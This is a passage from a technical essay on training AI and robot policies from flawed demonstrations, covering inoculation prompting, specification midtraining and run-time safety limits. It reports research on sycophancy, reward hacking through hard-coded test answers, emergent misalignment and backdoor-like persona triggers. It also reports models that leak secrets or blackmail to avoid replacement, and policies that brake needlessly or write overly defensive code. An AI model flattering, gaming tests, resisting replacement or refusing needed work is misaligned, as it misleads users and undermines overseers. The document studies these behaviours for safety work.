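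OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, as one would expect if its fault was pleasing people too much. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. The service it ran on had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company now tests for flattery before releasing a model and says that problems with a model's behaviour can block its release.

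This explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, without the reward weights or an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases. Still, the explanation is consistent with how fixed weights work, since each added reward reduces the relative influence of the existing ones.

A constraint would be harder to dilute in this way. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives ordinary goals fixed weights and each hard requirement its own multiplier. Had OpenAI set such a limit on flattery, the multiplier would have risen as user approval pushed the model towards agreeing. But a multiplier adjusts only to what a checker measures, and OpenAI was not yet measuring flattery before releases. *Learning Natural Language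 Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes turning a sentence such as "Do not reveal private data" directly into a measurable cost with a multiplier, but tests this framework only in a small text-based navigation task.

### Excessive caution

Most safety rules penalise doing too much, so a policy can often satisfy them by doing less. In the Surrey study, the method with the best compliance braked during 38.7% of straight-line driving, compared with about 30% for the other two reinforcement-learning methods. It accelerated during only 4%, compared with about 10% for the others. Some of that braking was presumably for pedestrians the other policies failed to give way to. The study doesn't report how often the car braked when no rule required it, so the amount of needless delay is unknown. The reward had no term for comfort or for completing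 the journey, and only the imitation term discouraged unnecessary braking.

Giving safety rules strict priority over the task makes excessive caution worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a robot asked to drive out for coffee. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a literal rule against killing would forbid the trip if it ranked above every errand. Tolerating some risk would allow the trip, but someone then has to state how much risk is acceptable.

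A more direct remedy is to penalise needless caution. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a heavy penalty for violations, a moderate reward for a correct stop, and a penalty the same size as that reward for an unnecessary stop. Suppose these values are −10, +1 and −1, and the policy estimates a probability q that a rule requires it to stop. Stopping is worth 2q − 1 on average and carrying on is worth −10q, so the policy stops when q is above 1/12, or about 8%. Without the penalty for unnecessary stops, it would stop whenever q was above zero.

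False alarms have a similar effect in code, because a model that loses reward for correct programs learns to write defensive ones that do less. Le and colleagues therefore treat a program as secure during training unless an attack visibly succeeds. Some insecure code then receives full reward, which is tolerable when later tests can catch it. The opposite choice is safer for a car approaching a crossing, where the engineer can accept more false alarms and use the penalty for unnecessary stops to keep the car moving.

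## Training with the rule as an input

A model can learn from a recording of a rolling stop without learning to roll by default, as long as training marks the recording as a rolling stop. In rule-conditioned training, the engineer keeps the flawed demonstrations, tells the model which standard each one follows, and asks for the written standard when the system is in use. The objective is the one for behaviour cloning with an extra input:

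$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_n \mid s_n, c_n),$$

where c<sub>n</sub> is the label, rule or instruction that accompanies recording n.

### One policy, two standards

In the invented fleet, drivers made full stops on 8,000 of their 80,000 approaches to empty junctions. Suppose a checker labels each approach "pass" or "fail", and the engineer hides the label on a random tenth of the clips. The best policy then stops at these rates:

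| Label the policy receives | Perfect checker | 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 80% sensitivity, 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pass" | 100% | 47% | 90% |
| "Fail" | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a perfect checker, one network learns both behaviours, and the label determines which one it produces. If a software fault dropped the label, the car would go back to rolling through nine in ten empty junctions. The weaker checker labels 7,200 rolls "pass" along with 6,400 real stops, so a car given that label stops less than half the time.

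In principle, asking the model for a pass produces the same behaviour at the stop line as filtering out the failures. The advantage is that the model still learns skills the label doesn't affect from the 72,000 rolling clips, such as how to keep its lane, read other drivers and begin braking. One weakness of filtering remains, because the car would still copy drivers' long waits for pedestrians the cameras missed.

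Language-model developers have long used labels of this kind, called control tokens. A marker in front of each training text records its quality or style, and the user later supplies the marker for the kind of text they want. *JevVibe* (Rezvani, Behrouzi and Sadeghi, 2026) describes two early systems for code. SVEN learns a "continuous prompt", a sequence of numbers that takes the place of words in front of a request and steers the model towards secure code without changing its weights. Removing the prompt restores the original model. SafeCoder instead changes the weights by training the model on instructions paired with real security repairs, so that the model writes secure code by default.

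This method needs examples of drivers following the rule and breaking it. If no driver in the data ever stopped, no clip would be labeled "pass", and training would not determine how the model responds to that label. The model would have to learn what stopping is from another source.

### Inoculation prompting

Large language models are often already capable of the better behaviour, and inoculation prompting takes advantage of this. The developer trains the model with prompts that instruct it to commit the fault found in the data, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use. Two papers introduced the method in October 2025.

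Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on short maths problems whose answers they rewrote in Spanish and capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered unrelated requests in English, though still often in capitals. In a second experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included the instruction, it reliably answered in French.

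Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the fault less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its default. In a two-way choice, training that raises the log-probability of a recorded action pushes the model's log-odds towards that action with a strength of 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gave it. Suppose a model would roll through 5% of empty junctions by default. Each recorded roll then pushes it towards rolling with a strength of 0.95. If an instruction to roll has already raised the probability to 90%, the strength is only 0.10.

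The calculation assumes the model has lawful default behavior worth protecting. A driving policy trained from scratch on the invented fleet's data has no such default, which may be why this research is almost entirely about language models.

The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), covers four tasks. Besides ordinary training, its main baseline was a model trained the same way but tested with an instruction to behave well.

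| Task | Fault in the training data | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Every solution works only on the supplied test | All four prompts beat the baseline |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambience always score high | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Finding common divisors | The model always agrees with the user, who is always right | Most prompts asserting that the user was right reduced agreement with wrong answers |
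| Replying to Reddit posts | Replies are persuasive but abusive | Four of five prompts lowered harassment scores |

The Python task resembles a workplace where people do whatever passes inspection. Each training solution hard-coded the answer to the one test in the prompt. Wichers and colleagues trained the model with inoculation prompts that asked for this hard-coding, then removed the request and tested the model on the visible test and two hidden ones. With two of the four prompts, the model solved more problems properly than it had before training, even though every solution it trained on was hard-coded. The examples presumably still taught it Python syntax and how to follow a request. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from changing the prompt.

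Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the fault before training. In four of five cases, how strongly an instruction did so correlated with its success, at between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was the Python model in the table. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, yet they worked, which the explanation about surprise doesn't account for. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

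The instruction also has to name the fault the developer wants to remove. Training a model on insecure code can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect with the training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", but the model still wrote insecure code, which would be a failure for a developer whose written standard is about security.

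Removing a fault also doesn't guarantee that the right behaviour replaces it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* revisits the common-divisor task with a test that blocks shortcuts. Placing the instruction after the user's message cut agreement with false answers by 20.9 percentage points on average, which would count as a success on a test that measured only agreement. But in every condition, fewer than 0.6% of responses properly corrected the user. The models instead refused, avoided committing to an answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's wrong answer.

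### How the fault comes back

An inoculated model can still produce the fault, and prompts other than the original instruction can bring it out. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked each model its name, using the answer format from the 90 examples:

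- Models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time.
- Of ten inoculated models tested without the instruction, seven did so in at most 1% of answers, and one had to be excluded because inoculation had failed.
- With the original instruction, the rate was close to 100%.
- With "When roleplaying, be funny!", it ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the training run.

Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also made the Hitler persona return in many answers. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only close imitations of it had this effect, so the risk depends heavily on the wording.

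*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness when the label was an invented token meaning roughly "quarantine". The rate of misaligned behaviour in familiar tests rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned the token, and to 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox. Negating the cue often failed to help. Developers naturally write instructions such as "never roll through a stop sign", and in an inoculated model the mention of rolling might affect behaviour more than the "never".

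Testers can't find all such prompts by looking for similar wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activity under each new prompt with its activity in the inoculated training context. Similarity in internal activity predicted the return of the fault better than similarity in wording did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models, but it suggests a way to choose which prompts to test.

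A model can also learn to treat an incidental feature of its training data as a label. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat, without any inoculation prompt. The model gave malicious answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, because the coding format had become a label for the bad behavior. In a driving fleet, if the drivers who rolled through stops most often happened to have one model of camera, its picture quality could become a label for rolling through stops.

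Training a model on its own outputs reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write deliberately false trivia answers, trained it on those answers with the inoculation prompt, and found no misalignment under harmless or opposite prompts. Under the original instruction, misalignment was still 11.6%, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. The same approach helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. It can't help an engineer who needs human demonstrations, because the model didn't produce them. Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

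### Losing the skill along with the fault

The model can also come to depend on the instruction for behaviour the developer wanted to keep. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) trained a model on playful answers in French, with a fixed instruction to be playful. Without the instruction, the model lost much of its French as well as its playfulness. In some experiments, even an irrelevant training prompt suppressed what the model had learned.

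If every training example begins with the same sentence and the test leaves it out, some of the apparent success in the earlier results may come simply from the test looking unfamiliar. In at least two of their seven setups, Riché and Warncke reduced emergent misalignment just by training with one bland system prompt and testing with another. When they reworded the instruction in thousands of ways, the useful behaviour returned, but in most setups so did the unwanted behaviour. They used small models and one training run per result, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

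Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the protection, though. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo prompt that resembled their prompt about insecure code but didn't mention the errors, and it gave no protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, more than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection remained even when the test used the same inoculation prompt as training. The method also seems to work in commercial training. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite a finding from a production system, where it led to a 75–90% reduction in the emergent misalignment caused by cheating on tasks.

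### Keeping a small clean subset

Stratified inoculation addresses both criticisms by showing the model some good behaviour without the inoculation prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) picked out the 5% of examples that showed the desired behaviour without the fault. They repeated these clean examples about five times as often as the rest, so that they filled 25% of the training positions. The clean examples came with varied prompts, including neutral ones, irrelevant statements and instructions not to show the fault. All the other examples came with the inoculation prompt.

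Tests of this method covered six pairs of behaviours, such as using technical terms while giving harmful financial advice. In all six, the fault appeared less often under unrelated prompts than it did with ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the desired behaviour. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the choice of prompts mattered as well as the repetition. Repeating the clean 5% worked about as well as using 25% or 50% distinct clean examples without repetition. Training on only the clean examples taught the models much less of the desired behaviour.

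Letting faulty examples into the clean subset teaches the model the fault under ordinary prompts, while leaving good examples out, with the inoculation prompt attached, changes little. An engineer can therefore use a much stricter checker than filtering would allow. Of the 10,000 hypothetical operations, 12% meet the standard for the critical view of safety. A checker with 99% specificity that recognises only 40% of the good operations would pass 480 good operations and 88 bad ones. The resulting subset would be about 5.7% of the data and 85% clean, and the 720 good operations it missed could stay in the data. The errors in the experiments were random, however, whereas a real checker might keep making the same mistake, such as passing every operation with good lighting.

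Anyone can still elicit the fault by asking for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the faulty answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, which weakened the fault roughly in proportion. They also tied the fault to a password, which a company could strip from users' requests before passing them to the model.

Inoculation adapters replace the instruction with a small set of extra weights. Riché and colleagues train one adapter on examples of the fault alone, then freeze it and attach it to the model. A second adapter learns the task from the mixed data, while the first already supplies the fault. The developer then discards the first adapter and keeps the second.

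The adapters work for faults that no instruction can produce. In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that the model couldn't use on request. Inoculation prompting didn't stop the model from learning the cipher. With the adapters, the model learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, even though its training answers contained no unencoded French. The adapters also succeeded in the other two tests of this kind, one with hate speech that the model refused to write and one with a model that followed instructions poorly.

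Across nine setups and five model families, adapters gave the best observed trade-offs between suppressing the fault and keeping the skill, but the confidence intervals were too wide to establish how much better they were. The simplest adapter created fewer accidental triggers than inoculation prompting but kept less of the desired behaviour. Because adapters need no words, they are the approach an engineer could most plausibly try on a driving policy. The engineer would need a policy that already stops lawfully before training on the recordings, perhaps one trained in a simulator.

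### Training on the written specification

Developers of chat models usually want their models to follow the written standard even when it isn't in the prompt. OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment for this purpose in 2024. A model receives a request together with the relevant part of the specification, reasons about how the rules apply, and answers. A judge model discards poor answers. The developer then deletes the specification from the prompt and trains the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning follows, using a judge model that has access to the specification.

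Deliberative alignment deletes an instruction before training, so the model learns to produce the good answer without it. Inoculation keeps an instruction during training and deletes it afterwards, so the model learns to produce the bad answer only when the instruction is present.

A developer can also leave the rules in the prompt without retraining the model. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) has the model reason first about the rules for a helpful answer, then about the safety rules, and finally check its plan against the whole specification. The developer can change a rule immediately, but each answer requires extra reasoning.

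In 2026 several groups tried teaching the specification before the demonstrations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained a model first on generated articles and other documents that discuss a specification and the reasons for it, and then on example conversations. In a small demonstration, two models trained on identical conversations about their cheese preferences. One model's earlier documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Each model then applied the explanation from its documents to other subjects, with the first preferring affordable art and transport and the second taking more pro-American political positions.

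The main test put models in charge of a company's email. Each model discovered that the company might replace it and had a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking secrets.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

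The middle row reproduces only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, not the reinforcement learning, so it understates what the full method might achieve. On Qwen3-32B, the version with reasoning also caught up when trained on up to 80,000 demonstrations.

Giving reasons for the rules also helped. After training on a bare list of rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

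Anthropic had similar results with Claude. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical in situations much like their tests. Harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the values behind the decision, it fell to about 3%, although the AI acted rightly in both sets. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

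OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is less encouraging. It compared a model trained on about 340 million tokens of documents about AIs behaving well with one trained on a similar amount about AIs behaving badly. After ordinary training in reasoning, the two differed little in realistic tests. However, the documents described fictional scenarios, and the models were not then trained on safety demonstrations. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone had far less effect than documents and demonstrations together.

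### Whether the rule changes actions or only explanations

It is easy to overestimate how closely a model follows rules it has read, because it can recite them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) distinguished reciting from following in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a shipping office whose Charter assigns voyages to crews by skill and by whose turn it is, without mentioning price. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about the Charter, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. In tests where the Charter's choice was not the cheapest crew, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time.

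Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones in which the clerk violated the Charter by choosing a cheaper crew. The resulting model followed the Charter 13% of the time. It still showed knowledge of the rules, recited them and stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before, so a developer who only interviewed the two models would have found them similar.

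So few demonstrations could have so much influence because only those 164 showed which motive the clerk was following. The other 8,028 fitted both equally well. Driving data have the same structure. A stop for cross traffic fits both "obey the sign" and "avoid a crash", and only the empty junctions separate them. In the invented fleet, 90% of drivers roll through empty junctions. Training a model on the highway code first would therefore probably help little if it were then trained on the raw recordings. The engineer would still have to filter, relabel or mark the rolling stops.

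After training included the 2% of demonstrations that conflicted with the Charter, the model also followed the Charter less often when doing so required a larger sacrifice. Before then, the size of the sacrifice had made little difference.

Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the demonstrations had a weaker effect. In another experiment, the demonstrations covered five of the Charter's seven clauses. Documents about the other two raised compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. In a second setting, which used an invented programming language, compliance with undemonstrated rules fell as training on the demonstrated ones continued.

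Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. The results may differ because they then trained their models on general chat examples, which weren't designed to contradict the constitution. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions only once, in a simple fictional world, and companies may have better methods for producing the documents.

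A model's written reasoning doesn't establish whether a rule affects its choices. When Baines and colleagues trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, the model often used ideas from the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew anyway. They couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. That question is easier to answer by changing the rule and checking whether the model's choice changes.

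## Enforcing limits while the system acts

A run-time limit checks each action before it takes effect and blocks or corrects any that would break a rule. It leaves the learned policy unchanged, so an engineer can add one to a policy trained on flawed demonstrations without knowing how the policy works. Penalties applied during training only make violations rarer, whereas a run-time limit can prevent them altogether if it detects them in time and a better action is available.

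### Shields and path filters

The simplest kind of limit is a shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield removes every action that would violate a safety specification, and the system chooses from what remains. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes the shield as a function S(s, a) that is 1 if action a is safe in situation s and 0 if it isn't. The shielded policy is then

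$$\pi_S(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,S(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,S(s,a')}.$$

A policy that copied the invented fleet would stop fully at 10% of empty junctions. If the shield removes the option of rolling through, the probability of a full stop becomes 0.1/0.1 = 1, although the policy hasn't changed. If the shield removes every option, the denominator is zero and the system must use a default action.

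A shield has to look ahead and act while a gentle stop is still possible. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that computing a shield in advance requires analysing every situation, and that the result may forbid too much. Its method instead uses the time between decisions to check only the actions available at the next decision. When outcomes are uncertain, the engineer also has to choose how much risk to tolerate. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% in a simulated world with slippery floors and lava, where the threshold determines how far the system must stay from the lava.

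A path filter checks a whole planned movement instead of a single action. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built one for robot arms that work beside people. The policy plans a short series of movements from camera images. Up to a thousand times a second, the filter takes the next piece of the plan, adds a full stop along the same path, and calculates everywhere a nearby hand could be by then. If the arm and the hand can't touch, the arm continues with the plan and keeps that stop in reserve. Otherwise, it performs the last stop that passed the check.

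In one test, the arm sorted blocks while a person reached across the table. Without a filter, the policy finished the task in 77% of runs but broke the safety limit in every run. With the path filter, it finished in 80% of runs and never broke the limit. With a reactive filter, which pushed the arm away from the hand, it finished in only 43%. The path filter braked the arm, which kept it on a path like those in the demonstrations, whereas pushing it aside put it in positions that the demonstrations didn't cover. Römer and colleagues had also left speed out of the policy's inputs so that a slow or stationary arm wouldn't register as unfamiliar input.

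### Control barrier functions

The reactive filter in that comparison was a control barrier function, which limits how fast a system may approach a boundary. Let h be the safety margin, such as the distance between an instrument and tissue it must not touch. The barrier condition is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller.

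In one dimension, an instrument moving towards the tissue at speed v shrinks the margin at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second, these are the speed limits:

| Distance to tissue | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 20 mm/s |
| 7.5 mm | 15 mm/s |
| 5 mm | 10 mm/s |
| 1 mm | 2 mm/s |

Suppose the policy commands a steady 15 mm/s toward the tissue. The filter doesn't change this speed until the instrument is 7.5 mm from the tissue. After another t seconds, the remaining distance is 7.5e<sup>−2t</sup> mm, so it falls to 1 mm in about a second and never reaches zero. In three dimensions, the filter selects the permitted movement closest to the commanded one, so the instrument can move around the tissue instead of stopping in front of it.

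### What surgical robots have learned from people

Most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. Research systems have gone further. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to do the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal. One network converts images of the scene into short instructions in words, and a second converts those into movements. The robot completed the steps without human help on all eight pig gallbladders tested, which were outside the body. Eight successes out of eight are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. The project page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the robot making mistakes and recovering from them. In one video, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once, and the first network redirects it to one.

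*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the about 18,000 demonstrations from which the robot learned. Two research assistants without clinical jobs recorded them after training by a surgical resident. Before each recording session, someone had dissected the gallbladder to achieve the critical view of safety, the check that surgeons make before cutting. The team also excluded about 10% of the gallbladders because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. The demonstrations follow the written standard only because of this preparation. They contain no case in which the right action was to hold off cutting, so they can't teach a robot to recognise one.

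Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, fixed sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal, totaling 135 minutes, on four live rabbits. They then tested the trained policy on four others. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, told the policy which phase of the operation it was in, and could take over at any moment. The policy finished the operation, including cutting with an electric current, in three of the four rabbits, controlling the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds. All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up.

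Several run-time limits applied to this policy. It could switch on the current only if its request was strong enough, it had made two requests in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, the system was armed and the operator's interlock allowed it. Another limit would abort the operation if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 mm from the point where it entered the body, but the largest error under the policy's control was 0.84 mm. In the fourth rabbit, one arm had started in an awkward position, so a joint limit stopped the robot at the hand-over and the surgeon finished by hand.

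Limits were worth having because better imitation didn't make this kind of policy safer. In a simulator, Yee and colleagues compared versions that differed in how much of the image-processing network was adjusted during training. As more of the network was adjusted, the average error in predicting the surgeon's actions fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument pushed dangerously far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Each version had only 16 runs, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

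### Two limits on one surgical policy

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, put barrier functions around surgical policies that other methods had trained. Their system first learns from demonstrations how the robot's arm responds to commands. It then applies two limits:

$$b_{\text{space}} = \lVert x - c \rVert^2 - r^2, \qquad b_{\text{behaviour}} = d^2 - \min_{s_D} \lVert s - s_D \rVert^2.$$

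The spatial limit keeps the instrument's tip x outside a sphere of radius r around a point c, such as one on a blood vessel. A similar formula covers cylinders. The behavioural limit keeps the robot's state s within a distance d of the nearest demonstrated state s<sub>D</sub>. At each step, the controller finds the action closest to the policy's that satisfies the barrier condition for both limits, with an extra margin for errors in the learned model of the arm.

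The behavioural limit keeps the robot where the model of the arm is reliable. Despite its name, it doesn't enforce a professional standard. If the demonstrators cut too early, the limit allows early cuts because they are close to the data, and it might block an unusually thorough dissection that nobody demonstrated.

Hu and colleagues tested the system on four simulated tasks, such as picking up a needle, with a spherical or cylindrical no-go zone in the way. These are averages over the eight combinations, with 60 runs of each:

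| Policy | Runs with a collision | Runs completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 87% | 10% |
| Imitation with both limits | 7% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning guided by demonstrations | 69% | 24% |
| The same with both limits | 0% | 77% |

The limits prevented most collisions, but they led to safe task completion far more often for the policy trained partly by trial and error. With the limits enforced, the imitation policy safely completed only 12% of the needle-picking runs. One possible reason, identified by Römer and colleagues, is that a detour takes an imitation policy into situations its demonstrations don't cover.

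The controller also collided in up to 18% of runs on one task, even though the paper proves that it is safe. The proof assumes that the model's errors stay within a measured bound, that some action always satisfies both limits, and that control is continuous, whereas the real controller acts in steps. The collisions suggest that at least one of these assumptions failed.

On a real surgical robot, the reinforcement-learning policy entered the no-go zone in all ten trials without the limits and in none of the ten trials with them. Ten trials without an entry are too few to rule out a collision rate of one in four. The researchers placed the zones themselves, so the robot never had to find a vessel. They leave detecting no-go zones from images to future work.

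### Standards that need a recognition model

Whether a limit can enforce a surgical standard depends on what the controller can measure.

| Standard | What the limit checks | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep clear of a vessel | Distance to a marked zone | Positions of the instrument and the vessel |
| Don't strain the entry wound | Distance from the shaft to the entry point | Position of the instrument |
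| Don't injure a person on contact | Energy of the impact | The robot's speed and an injury threshold |
| Use current only with the jaws closed | Jaw angle | A sensor on the instrument |
| Confirm the anatomy before cutting | Whether the critical view is complete | A recognition model and a pause |
| Stop if the anatomy is too difficult | No single quantity | A surgeon's judgement |

The first four are numbers, though the right number may depend on the situation. Römer and colleagues allowed their robot to make contact with at most 0.265 joules when it touched a freely moving hand, 0.014 joules when it might clamp the hand, and 0.001 joules when it touched the face near the eye.

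The controller should require a pause to confirm the anatomy whenever it receives a command to close the scissors or the clip applier, because it can detect that command without interpreting an image. Recognising the phase of the operation would be a poor trigger. In the live rabbits, Yee and colleagues' phase recogniser agreed with the surgeon 24.6% of the time, about the same as random guessing among the four phases. In earlier tests on a cadaver, it had typically jumped to the last phase, cutting, within 11 seconds, and by design it couldn't return to an earlier phase.

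Deciding when to release the pause is harder. The AI system in the Tel Aviv study passed about 14% of the operations in which experts thought the surgeon hadn't achieved the critical view. If a robot's recognition model had the same error rate on each check, and the robot kept checking until it got a pass, the chance of at least one wrong pass after five independent checks of an unsafe view would be 53%. The real figure would be lower because a model tends to make the same mistakes on successive video frames, but repeated checking would still make a wrong release more likely than a single check would.

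Asking the surgeon to confirm the anatomy is not a complete safeguard. In Tel Aviv, the operating surgeons usually reported success even in operations that the experts graded as failing. Surgeons would probably be just as quick to press a single "anatomy confirmed" button while the system is running. Showing a still image and asking a second person about each of the three requirements would take longer but make an automatic "yes" less likely.

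### How limits fail

A safety filter can enforce a distance limit only as accurately as it measures the distance. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained four kinds of policy to grasp a surgical thread. Even with two cameras and all the training data, 20–35% of test runs failed because of misjudged depth, and more demonstrations didn't fix it. A barrier function that relied on the same cameras would have the same error. If they overestimate the distance to the tissue by 2 mm, the speed limit in the earlier example becomes 2(h + 2). The instrument can then touch the tissue at 4 mm/s and push up to 2 mm into it without the filter detecting a violation. Subtracting the largest likely error from the measured distance prevents this, but it also keeps the instrument away from targets close to the tissue.

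A separate monitor can catch some of what the limits miss. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how the camera image normally changes after each command, and the monitor raises an alarm when the change is abnormal. With a camera on the instrument, it detected 95.6% of 320 failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. With a fixed camera, it detected 46.2% of failures. The average delay was about a second. An instrument moving at 50 mm/s, the speed limit in the rabbit study, travels 5 cm in that time, so the monitor can't replace a distance limit. It also doesn't recover from the failures it detects.

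It also learns what is normal from successful demonstrations. If the demonstrators usually skipped a check and the operation went well, skipping it would look normal and raise no alarm.

Sometimes no permitted action remains. Stopping is the usual default, and it worked for the robot beside the sorting table and in the fourth rabbit. But a car that stops in the middle of a junction is in danger, and a surgical robot that freezes while holding a bleeding vessel may endanger the patient. Two limits can also conflict, for example if the system must stay near the demonstrations but a no-go zone covers every state near them. The engineer should decide beforehand which limit gives way, using an order of priority like the one in a rulebook.

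Corrections can be jerky. A shield that let the instrument continue at 15 mm/s until it was 1 mm from the tissue would have to brake at about 110 mm/s² to avoid contact. The barrier function starts braking at 7.5 mm and never brakes harder than 30 mm/s². But a large α makes the braking abrupt again, because the instrument approaches fast and slows down late. In a simple path-following test by Hu and colleagues, raising their equivalent of α from 5 to 25 cut the average margin from 9.9 cm to 4.8 cm. A large α also magnifies measurement noise. If the measured distance fluctuates by 1 mm, the speed limit changes by 2 mm/s when α is 2 and by 10 mm/s when α is 10.

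The most persistent problem is that the policy still takes the shortcut wherever the limit doesn't apply. Suppose the car's shield relies on a map that lacks 2% of stop signs. Then 1,600 of the 80,000 empty junctions are unprotected, and a policy that copied the drivers rolls through 1,440 of them. A policy retrained to stop 95% of the time would roll through only 80. This calculation multiplies the failure rates of the policy and the shield, which is valid only if they fail for different reasons. If both depend on the same camera to see the sign, a hedge that hides the sign can make both fail at once.

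### When to retrain the policy

A limit is enough when the controller can reliably measure what the rule depends on, a safe fallback always exists, and the policy can still do its job after the controller corrects it. A no-go zone around a vessel whose position is known can meet these conditions, and so can a rule that the jaws must be closed before the current flows.

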